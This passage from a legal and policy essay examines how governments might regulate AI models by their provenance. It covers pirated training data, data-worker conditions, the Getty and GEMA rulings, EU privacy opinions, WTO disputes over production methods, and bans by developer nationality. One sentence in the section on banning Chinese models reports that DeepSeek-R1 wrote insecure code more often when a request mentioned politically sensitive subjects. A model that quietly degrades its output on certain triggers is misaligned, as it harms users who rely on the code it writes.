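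The presumption also gives companies a strong reason to demand records from suppliers or to switch to suppliers who keep them. A company that can't determine the origin of its goods loses little by reporting this under a disclosure rule, but it loses the sale under a presumption. This incentive helps only where honest suppliers can produce convincing evidence. Auditors cannot interview workers freely in Xinjiang, so the presumption is close to a ban on goods from the region. The presumption can also reward forgery, as Congo's misused tags suggest, because a false document becomes more valuable when goods cannot enter without one.

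A general presumption that AI models were trained on pirated books would be far too broad. Few developers could prove otherwise, so it would shut out nearly every existing model, including those of developers who had paid for their data. A narrower version could work more like the list of companies in the forced labour law. If download logs or recovered text linked a developer to a known pirate library, the developer would have to produce its purchase records or lose access to the market.

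### Where AI has a smelter

Developers are the closest equivalent to smelters in AI. Only a small number of companies train the largest models, and their sources are separate files before training but not afterwards. Auditors could check what these companies collect and buy, then publish a list of the companies that meet a standard. A domestic company that wanted to build on a foreign model could consult the list, as phone makers consult the list of smelters. Developers would probably want to keep their sources secret, as smelters do, and a developer that gives its weights away would lose little by refusing an audit.

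Cloud providers would not serve well as another such point. There are few large ones, and many developers rent computers from them, but they sell computing power and may know nothing about where a customer's text came from. Auditing one to find pirated books would be like auditing a smelter's electricity supplier to find out where the ore came from.

Chips are much easier to trace than data. Few companies make the advanced ones, and each chip can be in only one place, which is why export controls can restrict who receives them. The conflict minerals laws also apply directly to AI hardware, since semiconductors need some of the metals they cover. A chip maker listed in the United States may have to report on its tantalum and tungsten, while no comparable federal rule requires AI developers to trace their training data.

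Data vendors are a useful control point for a different harm, poor working conditions. Developers pay them to hire people who label images, rate answers and write examples, sometimes for low pay or with disturbing material. An auditor can't tell from the finished labels what workers were paid, but can check the vendor's contracts and pay records and interview its staff. A law could require developers to buy only from vendors that pass such an audit. However, vendors can subcontract the work, and starting a new vendor takes far less money than building a smelter.

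Like miners in Congo, the workers whom the law was supposed to help could lose their jobs if the cheapest way for a developer to comply was to leave countries where conditions are hard to check. Central Africa's mine certification system partly addresses this risk. A mine with a serious but correctable fault gets "yellow" status and can keep exporting for six months while its operator fixes it. Data vendors could have a similar period to raise pay or improve conditions before developers had to drop them.

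Text that developers copy from the web or from pirate libraries does not pass through an equivalent of the smelter before it reaches them. The nearest equivalent is Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that publishes copies of billions of web pages, which many developers use. It could remove a publisher's pages from future releases, but not from copies that people already have. Copying also doesn't use up the text, so a single pirate library can supply every developer in the world. Smelting does use up ore. A tonne that goes to one smelter cannot go to another, and an auditor can become suspicious if a small mine appears to produce more than its miners could dig.

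Stricter rules for some data could also push developers towards sources that are harder to trace, as tracing pushed militias towards gold. Synthetic text is the most likely substitute. A developer that had to document every book it used might instead train on the output of an older model whose sources nobody had recorded.

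## Refusing an import because of how it was made

A government may have no legal power to keep out a foreign developer's model, even if it knows how the model was trained. Most laws cover what people do inside a country or the characteristics of the goods it imports, so they don't cover training done abroad. An English court has examined this gap most closely, in a dispute over an image generator.

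### Getty Images v Stability AI

In 2023 Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued the British company Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions. The developers had trained the model on pictures and captions scraped from the web, and Stability conceded that some came from Getty's websites.

Getty's main complaint was about copying during training, but it dropped this claim at the closing stage of the trial in June 2025. According to the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Getty accepted that it had no evidence of any training in the United Kingdom. The court therefore never decided whether training on unlicensed pictures infringes UK copyright. According to University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026), the lesson for developers is that they can avoid UK copyright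 law by training abroad.

Getty still had a claim about importing. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, an article is an "infringing copy" if someone imports it and making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. A business that imports or distributes such an article is liable if it knew, or had reason to believe, that the article was an infringing copy. An obvious example is a shipment of pirated DVDs from a country that tolerates piracy. Getty argued that the same rule covered Stable Diffusion's weights.

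The first dispute was about the word "article". Stability argued that it meant a physical object, as it does in many other statutes, and that nobody can import or possess information in the ordinary sense of those words. Getty pointed to newspaper articles and articles of a constitution. The judge, Joanna Smith, agreed with Getty. The Act counts storage "in any medium by electronic means" as copying, and people now store files in the cloud and send them without a disk. If the law covered only disks, authors would lose protection whenever a pirate used a download.

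Getty lost the second dispute, which was about the term "infringing copy". It argued that under the Act, whether an article is an infringing copy depends on how it was made, and that making Stable Diffusion had involved copying millions of photographs. It did not allege that the model contained any of its pictures. It relied on a 2004 case about computer games, in which a memory chip was an infringing copy although it held the pirated data for only a fraction of a second. Getty argued that the model, like the chip, did not have to keep the copy to infringe.

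Stability replied that the chip had briefly held a copy, whereas the weights never had. Smith accepted this, concluding that the weights are "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" and that the copies the developers stored elsewhere during training are irrelevant.

Getty also warned that companies could escape the law by copying abroad and importing the results. Smith answered that Parliament could not have meant to cover a model that isn't an infringing copy. That answer is the weakest part of the ruling, because it assumes the meaning that Getty was disputing. But Getty's reading would have been hard to limit, because many products depend on copying during manufacture, and a court would have had to decide which of them the copying made infringing.

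As the court applied it, the Act's test depends first on what the finished product contains. This is odd because the test is whether making the product would have been lawful in the UK, which sounds like a rule about process.

### Downloads, hosted models and the appeal

Smith also made findings in case a higher court disagreed with her. People in the UK had downloaded Stable Diffusion many times, perhaps millions of times, and each download would count as an import. Stability knew that the training data came from the web without the owners' consent and included pictures with Getty's watermark.

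The findings were different for DreamStudio, Stability's online service, because the model's weights never entered the country. A customer in London sent a description to servers abroad and received a picture. Getty accepted that nobody had imported the weights. Even if Getty won completely on the meaning of "infringing copy", this part of the law would not cover models offered through foreign APIs.

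In December 2025 Smith let Getty appeal. The High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025) calls the meaning of "infringing copy" a new question on which reasonable lawyers may differ, and says the answer could affect software in general. Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI* says the central issue is whether a model must store an actual copy of a work to be an infringing copy. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* gives November 2026 as the hearing date. The Court of Appeal has yet to publish a judgment.

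If Getty wins, a court will have to decide whether the training would have been lawful had it taken place in the UK, a question the trial left open. Developers would also have a reason to stop offering downloads in the UK and serve the same models from abroad. That would be counterproductive for a regulator, which would lose the chance to examine the weights.

American law has the opposite gap. The US International Trade Commission can block imported articles that involve unfair competition. In *TianRui v ITC* (2011), a federal appeals court let it exclude railway wheels because the Chinese manufacturer had used stolen trade secrets, even though the theft took place in China. In *ClearCorrect v ITC* (2015), the same court held that "articles" means material things, so the commission could not block digital models of teeth sent from Pakistan over the internet. If Moonshot had built Kimi K3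 with stolen American secrets, the commission could perhaps exclude a disk containing the model's weights, but probably not a download of them.

### The Munich rulings

A German court has held two AI companies liable because it found copies inside their models. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI over song lyrics and won in Munich in November 2025. In July 2026 it won against the American music generator Suno over the compositions of well-known songs such as "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool".

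According to Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026), Suno accepted that it had taken the songs from YouTube with software that bypasses the site's download protection. It argued that its weights held only general statistical patterns, and that GEMA had obtained similar songs by elaborate prompting. But GEMA's prompts mostly named a title, some lyrics and a style, and the court found that the model, not the prompt, had determined the melodies. The court concluded that the models had memorised the songs, and that storing those models on German servers was itself unlawful copying. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the models to JPEG and MP3 files, which also discard some of the original.

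The Freelance describes this as a direct contradiction of the Getty ruling. The legal disagreement may be smaller, because Getty conceded that Stable Diffusion stored none of its pictures, while GEMA brought evidence that Suno's models stored its songs. Even under Smith's reading, an English claimant with similar evidence could argue that the weights contain a copy and are therefore an infringing copy. The claim would cover only the works the model had memorised, which may be a small part of what the developer used.

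The Munich court also ruled on the training, which took place in the United States. As Pinsent Masons explains, it applied American copyright law to the training and German law to the service. It spent 30 pages on fair use and decided that the exception did not protect Suno. It considered the American ruling in favour of Anthropic different because nobody in that case had shown that the model's answers closely reproduced the books. Its order forbids Suno to copy the songs for training, even in the United States, and bars it from offering the resulting model in Germany.

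Few other claimants can use this route, because the court's power over the American training came from a German law on collecting societies, which a novelist or a record label could not rely on. American record companies are also suing Suno in the United States, where a court could find the same training lawful. The Munich rulings may also be overturned. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) notes that the Suno judgment is not final and that OpenAI's appeal is pending.

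A Hungarian publisher's case against Google, now before the EU's highest court, could settle some of these questions for the whole EU. According to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*, an adviser to the court has suggested that Google could be liable when Gemini's answers infringe copyright. The court does not have to follow this advice.

The music industry expects to need more than court victories. In GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*, its general counsel, Kai Welp, asks European lawmakers to help stop AI companies from moving to countries that do not respect copyright. Developers can also avoid a ruling based on memorisation by training a model abroad on the same songs and then preventing it from reproducing them, without paying the composers for the training.

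### European duties that follow the model

The EU's AI Act tries to close this gap by requiring providers to have a copyright policy. Recital 106, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, states that this duty applies "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the training took place. The stated purpose is to stop companies from gaining an advantage in the EU by following lower copyright standards elsewhere.

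A recital guides how a law is interpreted but creates no duty by itself. The binding text, Article 53, requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which generally covers only copying inside the EU. A developer in Texas could therefore argue that EU copyright law doesn't apply to its training and that its policy need not cover that training. The recital is strong evidence that the legislators wanted the policy to cover it, but no court has decided how far the recital extends the duty. The AI Office can fine a company that has no adequate policy, but it cannot award damages to an author. The Munich court held that a company that fulfils the Act's duties may still be liable for infringement.

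Privacy law has a more developed answer to whether an unlawful history taints a finished model. Ireland's data protection authority put the question to the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, and the board replied in Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. It considered a developer that had trained a model on personal data without a legal basis, and it distinguished three situations:

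| Situation | Effect of the unlawful training |
|---|---|
| The model still contains personal data, and the developer itself uses it | Depends on the case, including whether training and use have separate purposes |
| The model still contains personal data, and another company uses it | The user must have made an appropriate check that the developer did not train it unlawfully |
| The model is anonymous before anyone uses it | The unlawful training should not affect later use that involves no personal data |

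A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract personal data from it, or obtain such data through ordinary questions, by any means they are reasonably likely to use. Developers often say that their models hold no personal data, and the board expects regulators to check these claims against evidence, including how well the model withstands attempts to extract training data.

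Suppose a Dublin recruitment firm downloads a foreign model to sort job applications. If the model contains personal data, the firm has to consider where the developer got it and whether a regulator or court has found a breach. The European Data Protection Board expects a more thorough check when the risks to the people concerned are greater. The firm cannot inspect the developer's offices, so it would read the published documents and look for past rulings. Regulators can also order a developer to delete its dataset or, in serious cases, the model itself, although such an order would achieve little once thousands of people had downloaded the weights.

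The opinion treats privacy much as the Munich court treated copyright. In both, unlawful training matters most while the weights still contain some of the training data. If a model is anonymous, regulators can still punish the developer for what it did during training, but a buyer can use the model.

### Production methods in trade law

A government that banned AI models because of how they were made would also have to consider its trade agreements. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have argued for decades about whether a country may refuse to import a product because of a production method that leaves no trace in it.

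The argument over refusing imports because of how they were made began with tuna fishing in the eastern Pacific, where boats followed dolphins to find tuna and often drowned the dolphins in their nets. The United States banned tuna from countries whose fleets killed dolphins at more than 1.25 times the American rate. Mexico complained, and in 1991 a panel under the GATT, the main treaty on trade in goods, ruled in its favour. Under the GATT, a country must treat imports no less favourably than "like" domestic products. The panel reasoned that the number of dolphins killed did not affect tuna as a product, so the United States could not defend the ban as a rule about tuna. It also objected that the limit depended on the American fleet's results for the same period, which Mexico could not know in advance. The GATT members never adopted the ruling, but it convinced many people that trade law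 prohibited import bans based on process.

The shrimp-turtle dispute of 1998 changed this. The United States refused shrimp from countries that did not require nets to have a device that lets sea turtles escape. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban. The WTO's Appellate Body found that it fell within the GATT's exception for conserving exhaustible natural resources, partly because the turtles migrate through American waters. But it also found that the United States had applied the ban unfairly. The United States had required other countries to adopt practically the same programme as its own, negotiated seriously with only some of them, and rejected shrimp from uncertified countries even when the boat had used the device. The United States then agreed to accept other programmes that were equally effective, and the Appellate Body upheld the revised measure in 2001.

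An AI rule could fail for the same reasons. If a country refused every model from places without European-style copyright law, it would shut out even a developer who had paid for all its data. The country would be safer judging each developer individually, accepting different ways of showing that the data was lawful, and applying the same conditions at home.

Whether two products are "like" depends mainly on their physical properties, their uses, consumers' opinions of them, and their customs classification. A chatbot trained on licensed books and one trained on pirated copies may differ only in consumers' opinions, so a government would need evidence that buyers care how a developer got its books. In a 2001 dispute over asbestos, the Appellate Body gave weight to health risks when it distinguished asbestos from safer fibres, but those risks came from the fibres themselves.

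A country that loses the argument over likeness can still rely on the GATT's exceptions. The only production method they mention explicitly is prison labour. Another exception allows measures to protect public morals, and the EU invoked it to defend its ban on seal products. In 2014 the Appellate Body accepted that public concern about how hunters kill seals could justify such a ban, though it found fault with the way the EU had exempted Inuit hunts. A country might use the same exception to defend a rule against models built with exploited data workers. The exception for enforcing copyright covers only measures needed to secure compliance with a country's own law, which usually does not apply to training abroad.

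A second treaty, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT), adds stricter conditions for technical regulations, which must not restrict trade more than necessary. It defines these regulations to include rules on "product characteristics or their related processes and production methods". A rule that removes nerve-agent chemistry from training data would probably fall within the definition, because it changes what the model can do. A rule that developers must buy books instead of pirating them does not change the model and may fall outside the definition. It would then have to satisfy only the GATT, not the TBT's extra conditions. In the seal case, the Appellate Body declined to decide which production methods count as related.

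The TBT Agreement covers labels more clearly, because its definition also includes labelling requirements for a production method, without repeating the word "related". After its tuna ban failed, the United States kept a "dolphin-safe" label, which Mexico challenged for years under the agreement. The United States won in 2018, after it matched the label's conditions more closely to the danger to dolphins in each fishery.

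The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) requires governments to regulate a product's performance instead of its design where appropriate. This makes rules about what a finished model does easier to defend under trade law, but a government may still be able to regulate how a model was made if it can show that testing the finished model is not enough.

### Whether a model is a good or a service

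All of this applies to goods, and it is unclear whether a model is a good. A disk with weights on it certainly is, but WTO members have disagreed since the 1990s about whether a file sent over the internet is a good, a service or something else. Getty's success on the word "article" does not help answer this, because it concerned only the meaning of a British statute.

Use of a foreign API looks much more like a service, and services fall under a separate treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). A country's main duties under GATS depend on which sectors it has promised to open. In a dispute over online gambling, the Appellate Body held in 2005 that the United States' promise to open "other recreational services" included gambling, so American bans on remote betting from Antigua amounted to an import quota of zero. The United States could defend the bans on grounds of public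 morals, but it had not shown that it applied them equally to domestic companies that took remote bets on horse races.

Many countries made their trade commitments on computer services in the 1990s, before anyone sold access to a general-purpose AI model. A court could classify chatbots as data processing, or it could classify a medical chatbot as a medical service, a category in which countries have often committed to less.

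| Measure | Treaty most likely to apply | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on downloaded models that give nerve-agent instructions | TBT and GATT | Whether downloads are goods |
| Compulsory label on whether the developer licensed its data | TBT and GATT | Whether downloads are goods |
| Ban on downloaded models trained on pirated books | GATT, perhaps TBT | Whether the two models are "like", and which exception applies |
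| Ban on a foreign API for the same reason | GATS | Whether the country has opened that sector |

Nobody is likely to settle these questions soon. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A government that loses before a panel can therefore leave the dispute unresolved by appealing, unless it has agreed to another form of appeal.

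### Source-code clauses

Other trade agreements may limit what a regulator can demand to see. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars each country from requiring access to a company's source code, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, selling or using the software. Governments adopted such clauses to stop countries from forcing foreign companies to hand over their technology.

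The agreement has an exception for regulators and courts that need the code for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action, if they protect it against disclosure. So Canada could demand code from an American developer it suspected of breaking a rule. It would have a weaker case for requiring every developer to hand over code before releasing a model.

It is unclear how much of a model's history these clauses protect. A list of data sources or a training log is not source code. Weights are numbers that nobody wrote by hand, so they don't fit the ordinary meaning of source code either, though a developer could argue that they express an algorithm. The program that trained the model is certainly source code, but the clause concerns access to the code of imported software. Developers usually don't export the training program, so a regulator could argue that the clause doesn't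 apply to it. A government that wants to inspect training should ask for data inventories and logs first, because they are more useful for most questions and raise fewer legal objections.

The clauses also differ. The CPTPP, a trade agreement among mostly Pacific countries, limits its ban to mass-market software. The clause between the EU and the UK has its own exceptions. The RCEP, a large Asian agreement that includes China, only commits members to discuss the subject, so Japan or South Korea could ask a Chinese developer for its code without breaching the agreement. In 2023 the United States withdrew its support for a source-code clause in WTO talks to leave itself more room to regulate technology companies.

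### Gene-edited crops

European food law shows what can happen to a rule about how a product is made when nobody can detect the process. Older genetic modification usually puts DNA from another species into a plant, and a laboratory can look for that sequence. Gene editing can instead change a single letter of the plant's own DNA, and the same change can occur naturally. If wheat mutates at the rate scientists have measured in thale cress, about seven changes per billion letters per generation, every new plant has roughly 100 new changes in its 16 billion letters, and a single edited letter would not stand out among them.

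In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited plants are genetically modified organisms. They therefore need authorisation, and food made from them needs a label. A company seeking authorisation must also supply a method for detecting its plant. In 2019 the European Network of GMO Laboratories concluded that a laboratory could detect a DNA change it already knew about, but often could not prove that gene editing had caused it.

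In 2020 researchers published a test, developed with Greenpeace's support, for a herbicide-resistant oilseed rape from the American company Cibus. The test looked for a change to one letter of the plant's DNA. Cibus had used gene editing while developing the plant, but it had told Canadian regulators that this change probably arose by chance as the cells grew in the laboratory. The test could identify the variety but could not show whether gene editing had caused the change, so the plant's legal status in Europe depended on the company's account of its own work.

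The EU is giving up part of the rule. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a regulation that treats many gene-edited plants like conventional ones, if the same changes could have arisen naturally or through ordinary breeding. Seed packets will still carry a label, and a public database will list the plants. Plants with more extensive changes stay under the old rules. The new regulation is to apply two years after it enters into force, so the 2018 ruling still governs imports.

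Organic farmers will still not be allowed to use gene-edited seed. This part of the process rule will remain in force without a laboratory test, because organic farming already depends on records and certificates at every step, and its buyers pay extra for them. A market for models trained only on licensed data could work similarly.

The comparison with edited plants supports dropping a process rule whose violations can't be detected, but only when the finished product is all that matters. An edited plant with the same DNA as a natural one is just as safe to eat, whereas two models that pass the same tests may not be equally safe. An author's complaint about piracy also stands regardless of how the model performs on tests.

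### Refusing a model because of who made it

A government can avoid having to establish a model's history by looking at its maker's nationality instead. The United States has done this with other technology through a 2019 executive order, which lets the Commerce Department prohibit deals in information technology from companies under the control or jurisdiction of foreign adversaries, including China and Russia.

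The department used this power against a whole company for the first time in June 2024, when it banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. The department reasoned that Russian law could compel the company to help the government, that antivirus software can read almost everything on a computer, and that Kaspersky could install malicious code or withhold updates. It did not need to show that Kaspersky had attacked anyone. Kaspersky had offered to let an independent party verify its products, but the department decided that no such arrangement would be enough, because a product that passed verification could still receive a harmful update later.

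A January 2025 rule applied the same power to a whole class of products. It prohibits cars whose communication or automated driving software comes from companies with a sufficient connection to China or Russia, starting with the 2027 model year, and extends to communication hardware for the 2030 model year. Carmakers must declare that they comply, so they have to find out who wrote their suppliers' software. The rule exempts most open-source software on the grounds that anyone can examine it.

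The Commerce Department's regulations already list AI among the technologies it can review. In March 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials were considering a ban on DeepSeek's app in American app stores and limits on how cloud companies could offer its models. A bill Senator Josh Hawley introduced that January would have banned all imports of AI technology from China.

The reasons for the Kaspersky ban apply well to a Chinese API, because the company that runs it receives whatever users type, can change the model at any time and must obey Chinese law. The same reasons are much weaker for downloaded weights. A file on an American computer cannot send data to China unless someone connects it to software that does, and its developer cannot alter it. The remaining danger is a fault already in the weights, such as the insecure code that DeepSeek-R1 wrote more often when a request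 mentioned politically sensitive subjects. Banning all Chinese models would remove that danger, but it would also exclude the harmless ones and would not address similar faults in American models.

A ban based on where a developer has its headquarters is easier to apply than a rule about training data, because company registers usually show that location. But open-weight models complicate this kind of ban too. Cursor, an American company, built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and a regulator would have to decide how much further training makes such a model American. If the ban covers any model derived from a Chinese one, officials again have to trace which earlier models each model was built from.

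Trade law may not prevent such a ban, because both the GATT and the GATS let a country take measures it considers necessary for its essential security in an emergency in international relations. WTO panels have insisted that they can review whether such an emergency exists, but the United States rejects this.

American law may be the greater obstacle. The executive order rests on a 1977 statute that does not let the president restrict imports of "information or informational materials", whatever their format. In 2020 judges relied partly on that exemption to block an attempt to ban TikTok, and Congress later had to pass a separate law against the app. No court has decided whether a model's weights count as informational material. If they do, the president could probably still stop cloud companies from selling access to a Chinese model, but would need a new law to stop Americans from downloading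 it.
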